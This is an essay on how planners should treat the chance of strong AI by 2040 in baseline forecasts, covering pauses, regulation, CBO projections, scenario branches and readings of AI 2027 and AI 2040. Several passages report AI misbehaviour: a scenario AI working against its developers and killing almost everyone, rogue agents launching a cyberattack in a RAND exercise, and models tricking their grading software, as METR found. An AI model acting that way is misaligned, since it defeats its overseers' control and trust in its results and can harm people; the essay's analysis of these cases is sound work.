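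Company leaders also began to ask for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination across the industry, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which had delayed one of its models over safety and security, suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. In November the AI Futures Project called for a pause in frontier development.

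Governments were much less keen. In late September President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" and vowed never to stifle AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI* (2026). On the 29th he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, unenforceable in court, on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but neither committed to limiting training. The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 and August 2028. A New York law on frontier models takes effect in January 2027, but it doesn't stop anyone from building them.

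None of this amounts to a slowdown yet. The pauses that had ended by October lasted only weeks, and each company decides for itself when to stop and restart. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. METR's November report found that the models it examined had been improving faster than before, over a period that included the summer's pauses.

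### Could a halt last until 2040?

Societies can and have held back useful or tempting technologies, in some cases for decades. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list biological weapons since about the 1940s, nuclear power since the 1970s, human cloning since the 1990s and inheritable changes to human genes since about 2017.

Most of these are poor comparisons for AI, though. A country that bans human cloning loses little economic advantage to neighbours that allow it. Nuclear power is a better comparison because it is valuable. Some countries stopped building reactors, but others carried on. If only one large country halted AI development, that would mainly change where strong AI appeared. To last until 2040, an agreement between the United States and China would have to survive at least three American presidential elections and each side's growing suspicion that the other was cheating.

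Limits on AI would be easier to enforce than limits on most software, because training runs need enormous numbers of chips and only ASML makes the machines that print the best ones. Governments could therefore cap training compute, but that might not be enough. If compute stopped growing at the start of 2027 but algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient every year, METR's time horizon would double about every 17 months and reach year-long tasks at 80% reliability in about 2038. If better algorithms depend on ever larger experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues argue, the same cap would stop the trend. To be sure of stopping it, a government would have to restrict research as well as chips, and research is much harder to inspect.

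A serious disaster could make all this politically possible within a few weeks. The incidents of 2026 were alarming but did the public little harm, and governments responded in proportion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think the pressure to regulate will grow as AI comes closer to replacing workers, which seems right. A planner might reasonably put the chance of a deliberate halt that delays strong AI until 2040 at 10% to 15%, a third to half of the 30% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give for regulation.

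Milder restrictions are much more likely, and their effect depends on how she has worded her assumption. If companies may train a model but not sell it, a choice OpenAI made itself with GPT-6.1 Astra, strong AI can exist without being "on open sale". The labour ministry's version of the assumption would then be false and the electricity planner's true. A law that lets only licensed people sign off accounts or prescribe drugs would delay the replacement of workers, but it wouldn't affect HLMI or full automation of labour as the surveys define them, because both are about whether machines could do the work. Only a halt to training and research would prevent AI from meeting any reading of the assumption that it has not already met.

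If strong AI would otherwise arrive in the mid-2030s, the chance of a delay past 2040 might be about 10% from a war, 5% from a crash and 10% to 15% from a deliberate halt, for a total of roughly a quarter. But the planner shouldn't simply take a quarter off her estimate. Members of the LEAP panel and Metaculus forecasters were free to consider wars and bans, and presumably did. Projections of METR's trend leave them out, and the AI Futures Project's forecasts and the HLMI question each exclude some of them. A starting point near 50%, chosen as a compromise between these sources, already includes part of the risk, so for reliable remote work she might lower it only to the low forties.

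## Deciding whether the assumption belongs in the baseline

A planner who puts the chance of strong AI by 2040 between 40 and 50 percent still has to decide whether to assume it in her main forecast. She can't decide from the probability alone, because forecasters choose baselines by different rules, and the choice of rule matters most when the odds are close to even.

### Likeliest, middle or unchanged

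A common rule is that the baseline should describe the most likely course of events, but which course is most likely depends on how the planner divides up the possibilities. Suppose she gives 42% to a world without strong AI, 33% to one in which firms adopt it slowly, and 25% to one in which they adopt it quickly. The most likely of these three courses is the one without strong AI. If she merged the other two, their combined probability of 58% would pass the 50% needed to put strong AI in the baseline.

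Forecasters can also aim for a middle figure, one that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The US Congressional Budget Office intends its economic projections to "fall in the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law" (CBO 2026).

The last three words of that aim add another rule, that current policy continues. Keith Hall wrote, as the agency's director, that a baseline built on this rule was "not intended to be a forecast of what will happen".

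This rule settles less than it seems to, because no law specifies how capable AI will be in 2040. It does exclude a new ban on training large models, so a planner who follows it should use a slightly higher probability of strong AI than her overall estimate, which allows for a deliberate halt. "Business as usual" is just as unclear about technology. It could mean that AI stays as good as it was in 2026 or that it keeps improving as fast as it did that year. On METR's tasks, the first reading gives an AI that can do two days' work, and the second gives one that can do a year's work.

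### What official projections assume

CBO's baseline already includes AI as one of several influences on growth. CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster as more firms adopt generative AI, while an ageing population holds back the supply of labour. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) reports that AI in this baseline adds 0.1 percentage points a year to business-sector productivity growth over the coming decade, making productivity about 1% higher after ten years than it would otherwise be. CBO has not published a figure for later years.

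Most of the baseline figures in the table come from *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (Swagel, 2026), the CBO director's testimony to the Senate. The participation rates are from CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026).

| CBO's baseline | 2025 | 2031–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of real GDP | 1.9% | 1.8% a year |
| Unemployment rate | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| Labour force participation | 62.5% | 61.9% (in 2036) |
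| Wages and salaries as a share of GDP | 42.3% | 42.1% |

The right-hand column describes a country without strong AI, or one where it has arrived too recently to matter. Nothing in the column suggests that machines will be doing most cognitive work.

CBO also estimates about a two-thirds chance that nominal GDP (output before adjusting for inflation) will grow by an average of 2.7% to 5.1% a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. If the remaining third is split evenly between slower and faster growth, the chance of faster growth is about one in six. That chance covers every possible cause of faster growth, including high inflation as well as an AI boom.

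Other current and former officials are more optimistic than CBO. The Trump administration expects real growth of 3.0% a year, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. The gap between that forecast and CBO's is more than ten times CBO's allowance for AI. Douglas Elmendorf, a former CBO director and one of Dynan's co-authors, said he would assume "a bigger boost from artificial intelligence" than CBO does, according to Columbia Gorge News.

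Energy forecasters have allowed for a wider range. The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI* projected that the world's data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, roughly twice as much as in 2024, and about 1,200 in 2035. It also included a faster-growth case that reaches about 1,700 in 2035 and a slower-growth case that reaches about 700. The cases differ in how quickly people adopt AI and how easily companies can build data centres. They do not separate a world with strong AI from one without it, and they end five years before 2040.

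The Government Office for Science, which advises the British government, describes five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) and treats none as the central case. By 2030, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks in two scenarios, matches most people at most cognitive tasks in another two, and outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in the fifth. The office hopes that departments will use the set as a "shared baseline", meaning a common starting point for their planning.

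Three of the five scenarios contain something like strong AI, but that proportion is not a British government estimate of its likelihood by 2030. The office declined to estimate likelihoods, so a department that needs a probability has to supply its own. Counting scenarios would not provide one because of how they were chosen. For the original set in 2023, the office combined the extremes of five uncertainties in all 32 possible ways, removed the combinations that made no sense, and had experts vote for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. The 2026 update largely kept this framework.

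### When the average describes neither world

Suppose that a country's output is 100 in 2026, and that in 2040 it will be 130 without strong AI and 250 with it. These numbers are invented. The lower one implies growth of 1.9% a year, close to CBO's projection, and the higher one 6.8%. If strong AI has a 60% chance, expected output is

$0.6 \times 250 + 0.4 \times 130 = 202$

Neither world has an output of 202, so a ministry that planned its power stations and training places for that figure would be preparing for an output 48 points too low or 72 points too high.

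Actual output would vary around both figures. If the standard deviation is 10 around 130 and 30 around 250, output has about a 10% chance of being within a tenth of 202 and a 68% chance of being within a tenth of either 130 or 250.

Aiming for the middle of the range causes a different problem. If the probability of strong AI is 45%, the median outcome is 143, near the top of the lower cluster. At 55%, it is 210, near the bottom of the upper one. An agency that followed CBO's rule would have to raise its baseline by almost half if its economists raised their estimate of that probability from 45% to 55%. The average outcome would rise by only 12 points.

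The average is still the right figure for some purposes. A finance ministry that wants to know what a tax will bring in across many possible futures, and can borrow or save the difference, could reasonably use 202. The electricity planner can't build an average power line, though, so she should publish two branches, each with its own figure, and attach a weight to them. Her summary might read:

> Peak demand in 2040 will be about 9 gigawatts without strong AI and 14 gigawatts with it. We give the second case a weight of 45%. We last reviewed this weight in November 2026.

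If a law or a spreadsheet requires a single number, she can enter 9 gigawatts, since that is the more likely case and matches the assumptions in most official projections she will combine it with. She should label it "without strong AI" and work out the case with strong AI in the same detail, because nobody will use a rougher version.

Two branches take more work than one, so she should first check whether her quantity depends on AI. For output in the example, leaving out strong AI lowers the expected value by 0.6 × 120, or 72 points. If strong AI would change the quantity by only 2%, the expected value shifts by 1.2%, which is smaller than the ordinary error in a forecast fourteen years ahead. The number of people who turn 18 in 2040 depends on births in 2022 and on migration, and strong AI can change only migration. She also needs only one branch if the quantity depends on AI but her decision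 doesn't, for example if she would build the same power line in both cases.

The size of the effect matters as well. Dynan and colleagues model four scenarios for the US economy, and the most extreme adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth. If growth rose by the same amount, output in the example would be about 149 in 2040 instead of 130. With a standard deviation of 10 around each, the two outcomes would form a single hump, because two equally weighted bell curves of the same width have separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. A single baseline of about 140, with a range around it, would then be adequate. The case for two branches therefore depends on believing that strong AI would have much larger effects than any that Dynan and colleagues model.

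### Preparing without assuming

A planner can leave strong AI out of her baseline and still spend money on preparing for it. If preparation costs *C* and would avert a loss of *L* should strong AI arrive, it pays on average when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

$p > \dfrac{C}{L}$

For example, the utility could pay $10 million now for land and permits for an extra substation. If strong AI arrived and the utility had no site, delays would cost the region $200 million. The purchase is worthwhile if the chance of strong AI is above 5%, so someone who puts it at 20% and someone who puts it at 80% should both support it.

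The threshold drops further, to about 2%, if the utility can resell the land for $6 million should strong AI not come. Without resale, it doubles from 5% to 10% if the land would prevent only half of the loss. If the same land will cost $12 million in 2030, when she will know much more about AI, it may be better to wait and pay the extra $2 million only if the utility needs the land.

The usual argument for preparing early is that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues describe both mistakes. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, developers could deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and officials would have to write rules in a hurry. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, governments will have paid early for technical staff and ways of testing AI systems, which they could use anyway.

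On the other side, money spent on speculative dangers isn't available for present ones. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups and prevent people from using AI for defence, and nobody can count the inventions that such rules discouraged. Sarma and colleagues also warn that the argument can justify almost any amount of precaution. If someone sets *L* at $10 trillion, the formula justifies a $10 billion programme at a probability of 0.1%, regardless of what the programme achieves. The calculation should count only the loss that the measure would prevent, and compare the measure with other uses of the same money.

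Sarma and colleagues suggest looking for measures that are useful in every scenario. That is good advice, but few people object to such measures. The harder decisions are about things worth buying only if strong AI comes, and for those the planner has to estimate how likely it is.

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of picking a date and optimising for it. They also recommend that forecasters answer conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under a different investment policy. Telling an official that an event has a 20% chance doesn't tell her whether her decisions would change that chance.

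The timing of a response should depend on the kind of evidence it needs. Security agencies should act when a laboratory demonstrates a dangerous capability, because a model that can help design a pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. A labour ministry can wait to respond until people are losing jobs or wages are falling, but it must create the systems it would need beforehand, since expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislation and administration. The ministry could design a larger retraining programme now and fund most of the places later.

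### From existence to effects

A planner who was certain of strong AI by 2040 would still have to estimate what it will have changed by then. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* is the best-known argument that the changes will be slow. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which took decades to transform society.

"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, getting people to adopt those products, and reorganising work around them. Faster progress in the laboratory speeds up only the first of these. The later stages depend on how quickly organisations learn, and in risky fields they should be slow. One of the paper's examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that the health-records company Epic sold to hospitals. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals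 it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so when it predicted sepsis, the doctor often already suspected an infection. Hospitals found such problems only by using the tool with real patients, and waiting for enough patients would have taken just as long with a better model.

The evidence up to 2026 fits their account. ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. But in early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found that although AI tools made some workers more productive, the aggregate statistics did not yet show any effect. Spending on AI is easier to find in the national accounts. Swagel names investment in generative AI as one of two main reasons CBO expects business investment to grow by 3.9% in 2026.

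None of this is much evidence of how strong AI would spread. The systems of 2026 produced acceptable work on only about one freelance project in six, so firms had good reasons not to reorganise around them. A technology about to spread very quickly could also have many users and little effect on productivity in its first few years.

Dynan and colleagues give two further reasons why the effects might stay small. First, the public may resist AI. In 2025, half of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about it, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Second, AI may replace other sources of growth instead of adding to them. They cite the economist Charles Jones, who found that output per person has grown at a fairly steady rate for 150 years, even though electricity and computers arrived during that time. On this view, AI could be as important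 as electricity and growth would still stay at about 2%.

The opposing case is that strong AI could do much of the work of adoption. When factories switched to electricity, they needed engineers to redesign the buildings and managers who understood the new layout, and both were scarce. Strong AI, by definition, can do most remote professional work, including rewriting old software, moving records between systems, preparing documents for regulators and training staff. It could also start the way a remote contractor does, using the firm's existing email and programs. If an established company still refused to change, a new one could use AI from the beginning and take its customers.

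This is a good reason to doubt that electricity's timetable applies. But adoption also involves waiting for trials to finish, contracts to expire and customers to trust the system. Suppose adoption would normally take 20 years, half of it work and half waiting. If AI did the work ten times faster, adoption would still take 11 years. Getting much below that would require AI to shorten the waiting too, perhaps through simulated trials that regulators accept. The Government Office for Science expects commercial pressure to drive rapid adoption in most futures, but it expects barriers to slow adoption in all of them.

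The invented output figures can show how much this matters. Assume that full adoption of strong AI raises output from 130 to 250, and that adoption proceeds in a straight line from the end of the year in which strong AI arrives:

| Strong AI arrives | Output in 2040 if adoption takes 5 years | Output in 2040 if adoption takes 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 250 | 168 |
| 2036 | 226 | 149 |
| After 2040 | 130 | 130 |

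If adoption takes 25 years, strong AI that arrives in 2036 adds only 19 points to output in 2040, about as much as Dynan and colleagues' most extreme scenario. Slow adoption therefore produces results between the two clusters. A planner forecasting output or employment should split her strong-AI branch into fast and slow adoption, or at least give it a wide range. The electricity planner has less need to, since data centres draw power while developers are still training a model.

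### Carrying the assumption through

Once a forecaster has a strong-AI branch, she has to apply the assumption to everything in it. The most common mistake is to change only one line of the model. The electricity planner might raise her figure for data centres but not change the one for offices, although strong AI that does most office work would probably empty some of them. She might also keep her old cost estimates for batteries and solar panels, although the same AI would be doing research on both. A labour ministry might assume that AI nearly doubles output but leave unemployment at 4.2% and wages at 42% of GDP. That could happen if displaced workers find other jobs at good pay, but the ministry needs to explain why it expects them to.

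Dynan and colleagues are unusually careful to specify what happens to productivity, jobs and the distribution of income in each scenario before they calculate the effect on the federal budget. In the mildest scenario, productivity grows half a percentage point faster than CBO expects, everyone's income rises in proportion, and nobody loses work. In the most extreme, unemployment gradually rises by two percentage points, labor force participation falls by four, and all the extra income goes to the richest fifth of people as owners of capital.

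Their calculations also show a less obvious problem with changing only one assumption. In the mildest scenario, federal debt after 30 years is 39 percentage points of GDP lower than in CBO's baseline, where it reaches 175%. Only two of those points come from higher tax revenue relative to GDP, while 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, the law ties retirees' Social Security benefits to prices, not wages, so faster growth would leave retirees further and further behind workers. Congress would probably not let this continue for 30 years. "Current policy", a reasonable assumption for a world like today's, can therefore be one of the least likely assumptions in a strong-AI branch of the model.

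Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) find similar complications over a shorter period. They estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could reduce US deficits by about 5% of GDP by 2036. But people might live longer and draw pensions for more years, displaced workers might need support, income might shift from wages to more lightly taxed capital, and interest rates might rise. Together, such effects could cancel more than half of the gain. CBO projects a 2036 deficit of 6.7% of GDP. A forecaster who adjusted that figure only for faster growth would project about 1.7%, while one who included the other effects would project more than 4%.

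Counting AI twice is another easy mistake, because much of the data planners use already includes it. CBO's growth rate includes 0.1 points for AI, and Dynan and colleagues define their scenarios as additions to that. An electricity planner who uses a projection of growing demand from data-centre companies and adds an allowance for strong AI may be counting the same data centres twice. Forecasters can also apply a probability twice. Someone who mistakes the figure of 202 for the strong-AI case and gives it a weight of 60% will get 173, which is wrong under any reading of the example. Publishing the branches separately, with the weight beside them, makes this mistake less likely.

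### Changing the weight

If a forecaster sets the weight she gives strong AI in 2026 and never changes it, her forecast will be out of date long before 2040. The Government Office for Science developed its first AI scenarios in 2023, published them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026. Over that period, the time horizon of the best models on METR's tasks rose from about four minutes to 12 hours. Sarma and colleagues think even annual reviews will be too slow if transformative capabilities emerge in the late 2020s.

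They also propose revising longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

The research trigger is harder to apply than it sounds. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days of agent work for every human day means that agents account for about three quarters of the total working time, so by that measure the trigger has already been met. But very little of that work was high-level planning. A planner who wants to use this trigger should decide in advance whether to count hours, completed tasks or research decisions.

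Sarma and colleagues also advise against treating such indicators as trip wires that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed professional examinations and many benchmarks that people expected to last for years, and none of these events changed policy much on its own. People argue about what a milestone means once AI has reached it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Their advice is sensible for policy, where an automatic response could be expensive and wrong. It is less persuasive for a forecast, because changing a weight takes almost no effort and is easy to reverse.

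The planner can therefore commit to new weights in advance. Suppose she gives strong AI 45% today and plans to check in mid-2028 whether the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks has passed four hours. She might raise her weight to 60% if it has and lower it to 30% if it hasn't. If she thinks the two results equally likely, the new weights must average 45%, as they do here. If she would raise her weight to 60% after one result and leave it at 45% after the other, she already expects to become more confident, and she should raise her weight now.

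CBO is a good example of how to publish the changes. Between January 2025 and February 2026, it raised its projection of total deficits from 2026 to 2035 by $1.4 trillion, and it listed how much of the change came from new laws, from tariffs and from immigration policy. A planner could do the same for AI by printing the old weight beside the new one, with the evidence that changed her mind.

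## How to read scenarios that assume strong AI

A planner with a strong-AI branch has to fill it with something, and other people have already written many detailed futures that contain strong AI. Some have a year in the title. She could easily borrow a date or a growth rate from one of them, but many of the writers weren't forecasting. It helps to ask four questions, in this order:

1. Is strong AI a premise or a result? Writers who assumed it before they started have given no evidence about whether it will arrive.
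2. How likely do the authors think it is? They may have published no figure, or a much lower one than the story suggests.
3. Is the text a prediction, a thought experiment, an exercise or a recommendation? Only a prediction fails if strong AI comes at some other time.
4. Which conclusions would still hold if strong AI didn't arrive? She can use those in both of her branches.

### Strong AI as a rule of the game

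The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, ran a *Worldbuilding competition* with up to $100,000 in prizes for hopeful but plausible descriptions of a world with strong AI. The rules set the scenarios in 2045, required that AGI had existed for at least five years, and ruled out major wars, other global catastrophes and dystopias. Each team had to submit a timeline starting in 2022, two accounts of a day in somebody's life, and a piece of art, music or video.

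The competition drew 144 teams from 44 countries. Its rules required AGI by 2040, so the number of entries that include it is not evidence that AGI will arrive by then. The institute wrote that "worldbuilding is not prediction". The second-prize team came from two research centres, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. In the summary of the team's world in CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest*, AGI has existed for five years, so it arrived in 2040, the latest date the rules allowed.

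Michael Vassar, who led the team behind the third-place winner, "Hall of Mirrors", said in the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast series that he didn't believe his own timeline. His best guess was that AGI would progress much more slowly than in his story, and that people would survive for that reason. He found it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even that fast and for people to still handle it well enough. The rules requiring AGI by 2040 and a good outcome therefore conflicted for him. He satisfied both with a single AGI whose owner keeps it in quarantine and lets it produce little except music and a few books.

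In "Hall of Mirrors", AI could in theory replace every white-collar worker, but most organisations keep their staff, who spend their days on office politics. A labour ministry shouldn't take employment figures from a scenario like that. The entries are better evidence of what people would like from advanced AI, which is what the institute wanted to learn.

RAND has used the same device for a more practical purpose. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise set after rogue AI agents have launched a worldwide cyberattack. Participants played the president's most senior security advisers and had to recommend a response. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting on its own, so they thought it very important to find out quickly who was responsible. Many also thought that an effective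 response to a rogue AI might be nearly impossible.

The second conclusion depends on how far the organisers had let the agents spread before the exercise began. The first doesn't depend on AGI, because a government under attack from another country also needs to know who did it. Participants also wanted tougher power grids and a response plan written in advance, and these don't depend on AGI either. A ministry could adopt all of these while considering rogue AI very unlikely. RAND's choice of scenario is not a reason to think it likely.

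### The year in the title of AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) intended *AI 2027* as a prediction, calling the scenario their best guess and their goal "predictive accuracy". In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain comes close to automating all of its coding in early 2027, and China steals its model. AI then speeds up AI research so much that superintelligence exists within about a year. When the company finds signs that its AI is working against it, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they carry on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone. In the other they slow down for a few months, which is just enough to prevent that.

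Many readers took the title as the date by which the authors expected AGI. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. With the lognormal curve used earlier to convert survey medians, a median wait of *m* years and a spread of *s* put the most likely moment at

$m \, e^{-s^{2}}$

years. For someone in April 2025 with a median of five years and the LEAP experts' spread of 0.9, that is 2.2 years, or the middle of 2027. Yet on these illustrative figures she would give AGI only about a one-in-four chance of arriving by the end of 2027.

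The scenario's year was also partly an assumption. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an AI safety podcast episode, Eli Lifland explained that 2027 was Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing in early 2024. His median had moved later by publication, but moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of work. The scenario's detailed timeline forecasts were added late in the project, mainly to explain the team's reasoning. They are therefore a better source for the team's probabilities than the plot is.

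Lifland also said that the authors tried to choose the most likely option for the big questions, such as whether the AI would share its developers' aims and how involved the government would get. They knew that many of the details were unlikely. For example, they had to give the AI specific goals, and thought the ones they chose had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

### How the authors graded it

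In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* checked the group's own scenario against what had happened in 2025. It found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
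| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A company valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's margin over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months among US companies |

The authors got 65% by averaging by category, because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors also scored the growth of METR's time horizon against two forecasts. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the speed of a central trajectory from their model, but at only 0.66 times the speed shown on their published graph, which contained an error. A strict grader would use the second score, because readers had seen that graph.

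At 65% of the predicted speed, the 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 become 32 months. The scenario's advance from automated coding to superintelligence would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and research staff, the authors moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. One of them later commented on the AI blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading.

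The authors deserve credit for grading their own work in public and for preferring the less flattering average. But they could grade only the ordinary part of the scenario, in which AI agents are unreliable assistants and companies build bigger data centres. A good score on that part is weak evidence for the theft, the explosion of capability and the takeover. The next test comes at the end of 2026, by which time AI in the scenario is making software research 1.9 times as fast. METR also estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but that figure covers progress from all causes, not only from AI's help with research.

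### A title that isn't a later forecast

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, which describes itself as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". It recommends that the United States and China agree to slow down, and in the story they do so in 2029. According to the group's launch announcement, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030, and the agreement delays it until 2040. The date in the title therefore doesn't mean that the group moved its forecast back by 13 years.

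The authors still expect AI companies to build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, gives his median estimate for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028. Kokotajlo himself contrasted the two scenarios on Lawfare, describing the first as his team's best guess.

The new scenario, Plan A, has several premises besides early strong AI. Both governments must come to believe that a race to superintelligence is more dangerous than a deal with a rival. They must agree to make all AI research public, which lets dozens of companies around the world catch up. They must also be able to find the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in data centres too large to hide and customer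 records would lead to many of the others. The two countries must also accept a balance in which each can destroy the other's computing power.

*AI 2040* recommends only the treaty. It presents the treaty's effects as predictions, so this part of the text is a conditional forecast of what would happen if governments adopted the plan. It says world output might double every year even during the slowdown. A reader of the launch announcement quoted a footnote that seems to put growth over the 2030s at about 200-fold, or 70% a year. An electricity planner who filed *AI 2040* under "late arrival" would have put it in the wrong branch, because it describes a world that AI has already transformed by the early 2030s.

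Critics have mostly attacked the politics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan gives China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. If the deal preserved a clear American lead, Beijing would regard it as containment. Being able to count chips doesn't resolve their disagreement about who should be ahead. Another reader asked why the American government wouldn't take over the AI companies, a popular and legally possible move that the scenario leaves out.

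A consultant the project paid to criticise the scenario had a different complaint, which was that the text mixes hopes with forecasts, so readers can't tell whether the authors want to hand control to AI in 2040 or merely think that nothing slower is achievable. The consultant advised them to remove every date after the treaty, since the pace from then on would depend on safety research and voters. Removing those dates would have improved the scenario and prevented the misreading of the title.

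The low odds of such a treaty matter to people deciding what to work on, though they don't refute a recommendation. Kokotajlo seems to have accepted some of this. Rodriguez and Cox report that he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Some of the measures they list, such as protection for whistleblowers and more technical staff in government, would be worth having even without a treaty and even if superintelligence were decades away.

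### Sets that include a slow branch

A planner who wants a scenario without strong AI could look for one in a published set. In two of the Government Office for Science's five scenarios for 2030, AI progress slows after 2028. In "Slow Burn", developers run into limits on compute, specialised data and what current designs can do. In "Open Frontier", a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips.

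These branches are slow only compared with the others. By 2030 in Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code, outperforms experts in cybersecurity, and handles well-defined tasks about as well as a competent human assistant. It is still unreliable at open-ended work and can't retain many of the skills it learns on the job, so it doesn't meet the planner's draft definition of strong AI. The narrative stops in 2030. In a short outlook to 2040, the office suggests that AI's economic effect might resemble that of information technology in the 1990s, or that a sudden breakthrough might catch institutions unprepared. The planner can use Slow Burn for the first few years of her branch without strong AI, but she has to write the 2030s herself.

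The office also left out any new action by the British government, so that departments could test policies against the scenarios. A rise in unemployment in one of them is therefore what might happen if ministers took no new action.

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, includes a more clearly sceptical branch among its five scenarios, which have two endings each. This branch, "Plateau", assumes that developers run out of good training data, agents stay unreliable on long tasks, adoption is gradual, and investors lose interest. CFG finished the text in April 2025 and described 2026 in some detail, so readers can check that description against events.

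Some of the scenario came true. Programmers routinely use coding agents, and models learn to trick the software that grades them, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol. But in the scenario, capabilities level off by late 2026 amid an "investment drought", while in reality Nvidia's sales and the time horizons METR measures both kept growing fast that year. The same mechanism could still cause a plateau later, for example if spending hits its limits in the early 2030s.

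One of Plateau's two endings also abandons the premise. In "Decentralised mayhem", a huge training run succeeds in 2027 and produces an agent that works reliably for long periods. Only the other ending can be counted as a forecast of stagnation.

CFG's explanation of its method gives a good reason not to count scenarios at all. The researchers listed 25 factors that could shape the course of AI and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research as a whole at least threefold. Nine conditions have $2^9 = 512$ combinations, which they cut to about ten by judgement. They dropped worlds with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse, explaining that these worlds are less useful to policymakers but not unlikely. Open models therefore lead to harm in the published scenarios partly because of what the researchers thought officials should consider.

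### A list for 2040 without an intelligence explosion

Forecasts that assume no strong AI are rarer. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo listed 19 things that would probably happen by 2040 even if no very powerful AGI or "intelligence explosion" occurred. He wanted to know what business as usual would look like, and what a sensible person should plan for without counting on it. Five years later, some of the items can be compared with what has happened so far.

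| Kokotajlo's item for 2040 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Models trained with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-3 | At fivefold growth a year from 2020, due in 2027 |
| A billion people talk to chatbots every day | ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025 |
| Self-driving cars (he was unsure) | Driverless taxis in large-scale use |
| Energy for training AI ten times cheaper | Power is one of the tightest limits on training |
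| All cars battery-electric | Most new cars still burn fuel |
| Most people own a virtual-reality headset | Few do |
| A household robot that can load a dishwasher, for under $50,000 | Robots still struggle in places nobody has prepared for them |
| World output a little less than double that of 2021 | Needs about 3.4% growth a year, an ordinary rate |

Most of the items about AI software have come nearly a decade early or more. Kokotajlo wrote that it would take two decades to build the applications people were imagining for GPT-3. The compute item may take longer than the table suggests, because the AI Futures Project estimated in early 2026 that no training run had been substantially larger than that of GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Most of the other items are progressing at an ordinary pace or slower. Cars last about 15 years, so nearly all new ones would already have to be electric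 for the whole fleet to be electric in 2040.

Readers corrected some items at the time. Kokotajlo had predicted cheap energy by extrapolating the falling cost of solar panels. One reader pointed out that transmission and distribution make up 44% of the cost of electricity, so even free panels would make a household's electricity only about 2.3 times cheaper. Kokotajlo then limited the claim mainly to energy for AI, since a data centre can be built next to its panels. He had left out medicine because he knew little about it. Another reader suggested adding a malaria vaccine, with about an 80% chance by 2040, and the World Health Organization recommended one later that year.

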